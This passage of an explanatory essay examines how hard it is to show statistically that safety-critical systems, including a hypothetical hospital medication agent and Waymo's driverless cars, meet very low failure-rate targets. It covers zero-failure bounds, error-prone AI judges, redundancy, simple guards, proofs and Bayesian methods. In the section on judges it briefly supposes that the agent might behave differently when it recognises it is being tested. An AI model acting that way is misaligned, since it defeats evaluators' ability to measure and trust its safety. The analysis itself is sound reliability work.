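When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so this becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence and below about $4.6/n$ with 99 percent confidence.

The hospitals' limit for events with two or more deaths is $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ per request, so they would need about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ clean requests. At 3.65 billion requests a year, that takes 300 years. The other limits in their norm are easier to test:

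| Severity class | Limit per request | Clean requests needed | Time in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury or inconvenience | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 11 million | About a day |
| Serious injury, no deaths | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 30 billion | 8 years |
| One death | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 110 billion | 30 years |
| Two or more deaths | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ | 1.1 trillion | 300 years |

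The 95 percent describes the method. If the agent's true rate were exactly at the limit, only one in 20 runs of this length would finish without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what people knew about the agent beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

A good agent could easily fail this test. If its true rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22 percent chance of going 300 years without an event. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74 percent. If one event happened, the hospitals would need about 470 years with no second event to support the same claim.

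Testing works much better for modest claims. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for industrial safety software. To support a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, a shutdown system must handle 30,000 demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence, or 46,000 for 99 percent. A laboratory might manage that many. For software in continuous use, the weakest claim that IEC 61508 accepts for level 4 is a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour. Supporting it takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of running a single copy.

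### Flight software and slow systems

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published the best-known version of this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years for the first failure, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies. Even after that wait, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

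Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can process each test quickly. If a system receives $K$ inputs per hour during a mission of $t$ hours, and its permitted probability of failure is $P$, then each input may fail with a probability of about $P/Kt$. Engineers would have to run about $Kt/P$ tests before expecting a failure. If each test takes a time $R$, the whole campaign takes

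$$\frac{R K t}{P}$$

Butler and Finelli worked this out for the same ten-hour flight, with a tenth of a second per test:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warn against taking much comfort from the lower rows. Engineers can't choose how often a system receives inputs, and a flight-control computer needs at least ten a second. Slower systems tend to do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. Someone also has to check each answer, which may take far longer than producing it.

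### What a clean record predicts

People who rely on a system may want a forecast more than a bound. Littlewood and Strigini provide one with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates and revises them as evidence comes in. They start with an observer who knows nothing and treats every rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability density for the rate is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so high rates have become implausible. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives another $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the rates gives

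$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers must first observe a billion hours without failure. If the hospital agent goes a year without an event that kills several patients, this observer should assign a probability of one half to a second such year and about 1 percent to a century without such an event.

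This observer also ends up 95 percent sure that the rate is below $3/t_0$, so the Bayesian answer matches the zero-failure bound.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, since nobody who has built a system is this ignorant about it. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46 percent chance before the test. The 1,000 hours add just four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence.

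### Diminishing returns from debugging

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes the system. In practice, developers fix the failures they find and carry on, and one might hope that this soon makes a program very reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th.

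Faults differ in how often they cause failures. Testers meet the frequent ones first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, reliability eventually stops improving because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

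Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program in an earlier experiment. The program still failed on about one input in 1,300 after researchers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, that would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

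### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

Automated cars are a practical test of these arguments because they rely on learned components and have driven a great many miles among people they could hurt.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95 percent confidence that automated cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

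The bound assumes no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for developers to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. The relative random error in a count of $x$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ at 95 percent confidence, so this takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety, as measured by deaths, before developers sold them.

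Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has driven about as far as the zero-failure bound requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to let the cars onto public roads.

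The evidence on injuries in general is now strong. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, so by Kalra and Paddock's formula chance could shift it by only about 15 percent either way, far too little to explain the gap.

Waymo calculated the figures itself, which leaves open whether the comparison is fair. It uses police data from the areas where it operates and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes freeways, includes practically no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Like Koopman and Widen, critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) raise the issue of automatic emergency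 braking, since the average human drives an older car. Waymo cites an insurance study in which it had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, which suggests that newer equipment explains only a small part of the gap. But Waymo took part in that study, which was still under peer review.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81 percent lower for Waymo, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The study covers 2021 to 2024, so it supports Waymo's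 later figures but does not verify them.

Much less is known about deaths. Clubic reports that Waymo had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer crashes. Those figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. That is good evidence of a large reduction, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

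If none of the three crashes was fatal, a rough upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, the limit is about 2.9. The mileage alone therefore can't rule out a fatal crash rate nearly three times the national death rate, though a national average is a poor benchmark for slow city streets.

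Waymo's cars still probably kill fewer people than human drivers would, because many of the things that prevent a serious injury also prevent a death. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these arguments rely on more than counting miles. They would miss a rare fault that usually kills and hardly ever causes a lesser injury, and a simulation of old crashes can't include a kind of crash that only automated cars have.

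Driving is also a fairly easy case. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate from human driving is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, 270 times aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition.

### Tests that match real use

Developers could test the hospital agent much faster than Waymo can test its cars on the road, because they can run many copies at once without patients present. If a request takes five seconds and a million copies run in parallel, 1.1 trillion requests take about two months. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost \$1.1 billion, which is expensive but possible.

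The hospitals, however, produce far too few real requests for this. The developers would have to repeat old requests or have a program invent new ones. Repetition shows whether the agent sometimes answers the same request differently, but it adds no new situations. Invented requests depend on what the people or program inventing them took into account, so they can miss hazards just as a list can.

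Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in later use must have exactly the same distribution. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the operating records, so the software looks reliable. A new customer's inputs are the same except that they occasionally include the combination, and when they do, the software stops doing its job.

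For the agent, even a tiny mismatch between the tests and real use could hide a failure rate above the limit. Suppose doctors send a certain kind of request about four times a year, or once in a billion requests, and one in 100 of these leads to several deaths. Such an event would happen about once every 27 years, nearly four times as often as the limit allows. If the test set leaves out this kind of request, a trillion tests without a failure will provide no evidence about it.

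Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully characterise the input distribution of a complex system such as an automated car, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. He adds that a lower target requires a more exact estimate, so an approximation good enough for a target of one failure in 1,000 may be useless for a target of one in a trillion.

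Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject this use of statistics more broadly in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that most software doesn't have a constant probability of failure, because its behaviour depends on stored data and a changing environment. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles leap days could have run without failure from March 2016 until 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Two months of parallel tests could likewise miss a failure that appears only after the hospital agent has been adding to the same patient's record for three years.

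These objections are sound, but they count mainly against optimistic conclusions. A researcher who has reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem defends the simple calculation in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The calculation shows how overconfident a claim is by working out what the evidence would prove if nothing changed and all of it stayed relevant. If the agent needs 300 failure-free years under these ideal assumptions, complications such as counters and leap days won't reduce that number.

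### Judges that make mistakes

A test also needs a way to decide whether each output was right. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms. A serious injury on the road is hard to overlook, but nobody gets hurt in a simulated hospital, so a judge has to recognise a dangerous order from the text alone.

Suppose the developers test for wrong doses. The hospitals' risk budget allows two wrong treatments a year to reach patients. If staff catch 99 of every 100 wrong treatments, and all of them are wrong doses, the agent can order at most 200 wrong doses a year, or about one in 18 million requests. The developers run 100 million test requests and have another language model judge the orders. It flags 90 percent of wrong doses and one in 10,000 correct orders.

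An agent exactly at the limit would order about 5.5 wrong doses, and the judge would catch five. The judge passes 99.99 percent of correct orders, but it would still flag about 10,000 of them, or about 1,800 false alarms for every wrong dose. The total would be 10,005 flagged orders. An agent ten times worse would order 55 wrong doses, and the total would be about 10,050. Chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms by about 100 either way, so the totals can't distinguish an acceptable agent from one whose failure rate is ten times the limit.

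Pharmacists could pick out the false alarms. Reviewing 10,000 flagged orders at five minutes each would take about 830 hours. A test of 1.1 trillion requests would produce 110 million flagged orders, which would take one person about 4,600 years of full-time work to review.

Missed failures cause a different problem, because nobody reviews an order that the judge has passed. If the judge misses a share $m$ of all failures, a clean result supports only

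$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

If the judge misses a tenth of the wrong orders ($m = 0.1$), the bound rises by only about 11 percent, which hardly matters. But $m$ is hard to estimate. Developers can plant wrong orders among the tests, and if the judge catches 29 out of 29, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. However, they can plant only mistakes they have thought of. A judge trained on similar data might miss the same errors the agent makes, such as halving doses when the notes come through one make of scanner. For that failure, $m$ could be close to 1, and running more tests would do little to reveal it. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

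### Evidence after retraining

The bound applies to the version that ran the tests. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless engineers can justify why the earlier results still apply. For a small change to conventional code, they may be able to show which functions it can't affect. They can't show this after retraining, because nobody can currently trace what each changed parameter does.

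If the hospitals replace the agent's model every six months, each version handles about 1.8 billion requests, and the record starts again with the next version. Six months without a multiple-death event supports an upper bound of $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ such events per request, which is 600 times the limit.

Waymo's published rates combine all its software and hardware versions. The company says that separating the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new version through a separate safety process before release. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on road safety, but it could hide a bad update. If each version drove 50 million miles, it would have about 34 injury crashes at current rates, while human drivers would have about 190, so a rise to the human injury rate would be clear. Fifty million miles without a death, however, would support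 only an upper limit of six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate.

Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict, since a new version usually has much in common with the old one. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that allows for changes in a car or its use, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on what people could justify before the driving began. The hospitals could also keep one version in service longer to collect more evidence about it, but they would then keep any faults that retraining might have fixed.

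## Evidence for rates lower than testing can show

The hospitals can't wait 300 years for test results, so they need other reasons to believe that the agent's worst failures are rare. They might point to how carefully the developers built it, to backups that catch its mistakes, or to mathematical proofs about its behaviour. Engineers rely on all of these for ordinary software, but each is much weaker evidence for a learned system.

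### Careful development

Aviation regulators accept flight-critical software largely because its developers followed a demanding process. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much a process's good record is worth. Suppose a company has used one process for $n$ products, and all of them reached the required reliability. If each product has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and every value of $p$ seemed equally plausible at the start, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is

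$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, the probability of another success is 11/12, so the next product has an 8 percent chance of falling short. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would take 998 successes without a failure. If the hospital agent's developers released a new model every six months and all 20 models in ten years met the target, the 21st would still have a 4.5 percent chance of missing it.

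Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic. The formula treats the new product as similar to the old ones, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They ask, for example, how much experience with automatic landing systems should count as evidence about electronic flight controls. It is also hard to know whether the earlier products succeeded. Six months without an event that killed several patients wouldn't show that a model had met a limit of $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ per request.

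Aviation's software standard sets no maximum failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were demanding a tiny failure probability and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepting evidence that was too weak. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that aviation's safety record justifies how regulators certify aircraft. They credit that record to engineers' understanding of the design, as well as to following rules. Engineers must understand the design almost completely and explain why each hazard can't arise or won't lead to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for learned systems. The agent's developers could therefore adopt every applicable aviation procedure and still lack the understanding that made those procedures work.

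Failing to estimate software's failure rate can also misdirect safety work. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows this with a small fault tree. A program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part has a failure rate of $10^{-2}$. A third part, with a rate of $10^{-5}$, can cause the accident by itself. Analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low rate, such as $10^{-31}$, which makes the third part look like the only one worth improving. If the program's rate is really $10^{-2}$, the program and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of $10^{-4}$ (assuming independence), ten times as often as the third part.

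In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the dispute about 20 years later. Many people had cited their earlier paper as proof that nobody could justify claiming fewer than $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand for software. They deny having set any such limit and say the achievable figure depends on the system and the evidence. They call a universal limit "absurd" because safety software ranges from a few lines in a nuclear protection system to the huge networks that control air traffic. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important.

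They also explain that reviews and other good practices find and remove faults, so they support the claim that a program has no faults, but don't directly support the claim that its faults cause a failure only once in a billion hours. This distinction matters for the hospital agent because language models are already known to make mistakes.

### Backups that fail together

If two systems each fail on one request in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one request in 100 million. In general,

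$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails, given that } A \text{ fails})$$

The last factor equals B's ordinary failure probability only if A's failure makes B's no more likely.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000, and six programs never failed. If the failures had been independent, about 126 inputs would have made two or more programs fail, but 1,255 did.

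The students sometimes made similar mistakes, but programs can fail together even without that. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs chosen separately, the probability that both fail is

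$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two agents failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the product of their failure rates. Suppose that one request in 100 is hard, and that each of two medication agents fails on one hard request in 100, independently of the other, and on no other requests. Each agent then fails on one request in 10,000, so multiplying their rates predicts that both will fail on one request in 100 million. Both actually fail on one request in a million, which is 100 times as often.

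Redundant learned systems can also fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a collision in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless taxi, which dragged the victim. They doubt that any test set included such a scene, so a second perception system might well have misread it too. They add that testing can't feasibly validate independence. Showing directly that two agents fail together only once in 100 million requests takes as much testing as showing the same failure rate for one agent.

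A system can also lose the benefit of redundant parts by combining their outputs poorly. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

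Redundancy still helps, because two different systems usually fail together less often than a single system fails. But the hospitals can't assume that the joint failure rate is as low as the product of the two separate rates.

### A simple guard that may be perfect

The calculation is better if one of the two systems is simple enough to have no faults. In a 2012 paper, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby consider a complex channel A with failure probability $p_A$, and a simple channel B that has a probability $q_B$ of being imperfect. A perfect channel never fails in its intended use. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if B is imperfect, so even if an imperfect B fails every time A does,

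$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times q_B$$

The two factors can be multiplied because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. A hard request makes both channels more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into B.

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software, although nobody can be certain of it. The hospitals could write a conventional program that compares each order with a table of maximum doses and blocks anything higher. If the agent exceeds a maximum once in ten million requests, and the hospitals are 99.9 percent sure that the guard is perfect, the probability that such an order gets past it is at most

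$$10^{-7} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-10}$$

per request. This is an average of two very different possibilities. Most likely, the guard stops every such order for as long as the hospitals use it. But there is one chance in 1,000 that it is faulty, in which case about one excessive order could get through each day.

Engineers have good ways of raising their confidence in small programs, such as testing every possible input. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which have 134 million combinations. A simple backup can also make a less demanding target for the software acceptable. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the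 evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Tests after the plant was licensed supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

The main weakness of a guard is its narrow scope. If the agent orders a wrong dose once in a million requests, and a tenth of those doses are above the maximum, a perfect guard reduces the rate of wrong doses by only 10 percent. It does not catch a halved antibiotic dose or a normal dose for the wrong patient. Stricter limits would catch more errors, but they would also block legitimate orders, such as high doses of morphine for patients who are tolerant to it.

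The guard also needs reliable information. If a patient's recorded weight is too high, a guard that uses it to calculate the maximum dose can approve an overdose. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this need for reliable information the main obstacle for self-driving cars. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard that must recognise pedestrians usually needs machine learning itself. In that case, nobody can show that the guard is nearly perfect.

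One proposal is to copy the layers of protection in nuclear plants. A learned safety system could handle most of the main system's mistakes, and a crude but well-understood emergency system could handle the rest. The learned layer needs only modest reliability, since it only has to make emergency interventions rare enough for people to tolerate. The overall safety claim then depends on the emergency system and covers only the dangers that system can detect.

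### Proofs about neural networks

A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that no tester thought of. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of small neural networks. They applied it to 45 experimental networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network takes a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and has 300 units that either pass on a value or output zero. If we fix which units pass on a value and which output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which a computer can check. There are up to $2^{300}$ such combinations, so the program has to rule out large groups of them together. For example, Reluplex proved for most of the networks that, under stated conditions, they would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead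 and approaching.

For image classifiers, researchers more often try to prove *local robustness*, meaning that no change below a certain size to a particular image will change the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby, in a revision from June 2025, report that such guarantees work only for fairly simple systems and not for a self-driving car's object detector. They also object that robustness is the wrong property, because a robust network can consistently mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Engineers want to prove that the network recognises pedestrians, but that would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

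The same obstacle applies to the hospital agent. A team might prove that a small network never recommends more than 7 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, because that rule involves only numbers, but nobody has a formula for "the agent does what the doctor meant".

Even a correct proof applies only to a mathematical description of the system. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that violated properties of neural networks which verification programs had supposedly proved. The verification used exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round their numbers. Mistakes in proofs are also hard to allow for in a safety calculation because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. In their 2011 review, they complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to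 be false.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of proof. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

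The result can be a limit on a probability, so the proposal could in principle show that a system meets a numerical safety target. For the hospitals, the world model would have to describe how drugs affect patients and how staff respond to orders. The verifier might then prove that the agent causes a multiple-death event on fewer than $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ of requests.

Such a proof would have an advantage over a list of hazards. If it covered every possible patient record, it would cover the records from one make of scanner, even if nobody suspected a problem with them. But it couldn't cover anything missing from the world model, such as an unknown interaction between two drugs. A team that can't list every hazard has little reason to think its world model includes them all.

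Supporters of the proposal answer that a world model can be deliberately cautious and allow for a range of possible drug effects. The verifier could check each proposed action before the system carries it out, instead of analysing a huge network. AI systems might also help write the models and proofs. These ideas could reduce the labour considerably, but a better theorem prover doesn't add to our knowledge of how drugs interact. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They seem most promising for narrow tasks whose surroundings people already understand well.

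### Doubt about the argument

A claim about a very low failure rate can be wrong because of a mistaken assumption, a faulty proof or a missing hazard. Bishop and colleagues show how much this possibility matters. Suppose that an expert is confident, with probability $1-x$, that a system's failure probability per demand is no higher than $y$. The expert has said nothing else, so the most pessimistic belief consistent with the statement is that the failure probability is exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

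$$(1-x)\,y + x \times 1 = x + y - xy$$

For a claim of $10^{-9}$ held with 99.9 percent confidence, $y = 10^{-9}$ and $x = 10^{-3}$, so

$$10^{-3} + 10^{-9} - 10^{-12} \approx 0.001000001$$

The expert's statement supports a failure probability of only about one in 1,000, a million times the probability claimed. Claiming a lower probability would hardly help, because the expert's doubt of one in 1,000 would remain even if $y = 0$. To support exactly one in 1,000, the expert could instead be 99.91 percent confident in a claim of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues derive the bound for failures per demand and leave open whether it extends to hourly rates, such as those used in aviation.

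The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make a similar point about disasters in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ is the event that the safety argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Safety reports usually give only $P(X \mid A)$, which assumes that $A$ holds. Such an assumption failed in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

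Bishop and colleagues' bound is the special case in which a flawed safety argument means certain failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg allow for a lower probability of failure. For example, a flawed argument that a particle collider is safe wouldn't make the collider likely to destroy the Earth. If the hospitals' safety argument is wrong, the agent might kill several patients on one request in a billion, but it certainly doesn't do so on every request. Testing can quickly rule out the highest failure rates.

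### Prior confidence and a clean record

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this kind of doubt with test results. An assessor states a few beliefs, such as $x$ and $y$, and the method finds the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs that fits both them and the tests. After $n$ demands without a failure, the system can't be one that always fails. The most damaging possibility is now a failure probability near $1/n$, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have passed by luck. If $x$ is small and $n$ is well above 1, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about

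$$y + \frac{x}{e\,n}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Before testing, this supports a failure probability of only 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it supports 0.00057, which is close to the original claim.

The same method gives a striking result for the hospitals. Suppose they have some confidence, before testing, that the agent causes a multiple-death event on no more than one request in a trillion. The number of clean requests they would then need to support their limit of $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ is:

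| Confidence before testing | Clean requests needed | Time in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 210 million | 3 weeks |
| 99 percent | 2.1 billion | 7 months |
| 90 percent | 23 billion | 6 years |
| 50 percent | 160 billion | 44 years |

Three weeks of clean use would be enough, instead of 300 years, only if the hospitals could justify 99.9 percent confidence in an extraordinarily low rate before seeing any results. Nearly all the evidence would therefore have to come from that prior confidence, shown in the first column. A record of 20 successful models out of 20 would still leave a 4.5 percent doubt about the next model, even if "success" had meant meeting the one-in-a-trillion claim. Offsetting that doubt would take about 2.7 years of clean use, but the developers replace the model every six months.

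Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the driving needed if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. Kalra and Paddock's figures for road deaths can illustrate this. Suppose an assessor has some confidence that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, and makes the most pessimistic assumption otherwise, that the car is barely worse than human drivers. To become 95 percent sure that the car is no worse than human drivers, an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs 69 million miles without a death. One who starts with 50 percent needs 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and one who starts with 10 percent needs 476 million.

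A pessimistic assumption has to suit the forecast it is used for. Bishop and colleagues warn that the beliefs that give the worst forecast for the next demand don't generally give the worst forecast for a lifetime of demands, so an assessor who uses them for both may be too optimistic about the lifetime. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over from automated cars.

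Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning to explain how aviation can justify such low rates. If assessors are 95 percent confident that a system has no relevant faults, it has at least a 95 percent chance of never failing. If it then passes a test without failing, it has, in the worst case, about a 96 percent chance of running for another ten times as long without failure. Manufacturers could therefore test for 10,000 hours to support the first year's 100,000 hours of flying, then use that year's record to support the next. The engineer Philip Koopman has objected that the first passengers accept a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the estimated risk is acceptable in every year.

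This works best for a system that may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could more comfortably believe that a simple, formally checked program has no faults than that a complex program has faults but hardly ever fails. An expert could believe that the hospitals' dose guard has no faults, but for the language model, the hospitals would need an expert to believe that it hardly ever fails despite its faults.

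### Combining evidence for learned components

Burton sorts the evidence for a machine-learning component into four categories:

- direct measurements of its failure rate;
- tests of particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- measures that catch errors during use;
- choices made during design, such as better training data.

He expects that none of these will normally be enough alone, but that each can strengthen the others. For instance, a car's software can often filter out an isolated error in detecting a pedestrian, but several errors in a row are more dangerous, so measuring how errors cluster shows how much the filter can help. His scheme doesn't produce a combined probability. Engineers still have to make what he calls a "leap of faith" from the evidence to the failure rate in use, and he wants that leap to be as small as possible.

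Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do calculate a combined figure. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. It may miss a sign without warning the rest of the car no more than twice in 1,000 times, and they want 99.99 percent confidence in their statistical estimates. If $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper limit on the failure rate from tests, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that the car is outside the conditions the tests represent, then

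$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

The last term assumes that the component always fails outside those conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else. The researchers then add other evidence and calculate how high $p_{\text{test}}$ may be:

| Evidence considered so far | Highest acceptable $p_{\text{test}}$ |
|---|---|
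| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| The car is outside the tested conditions 0.05 percent of the time | 0.0015 |
| A monitor detects at least 30 percent of the failures | 0.0021 |
| A location check catches about half of the use outside those conditions | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 percent of the test images have the wrong label | 0.0015 |

In this calculation, better evidence about the labels would help most, because wrong labels cancel out the combined benefit of the monitor and the location check. Kläs and colleagues give the location check a number because they can estimate how often cars leave Germany. They also recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that anyone can justify a detection rate for them.

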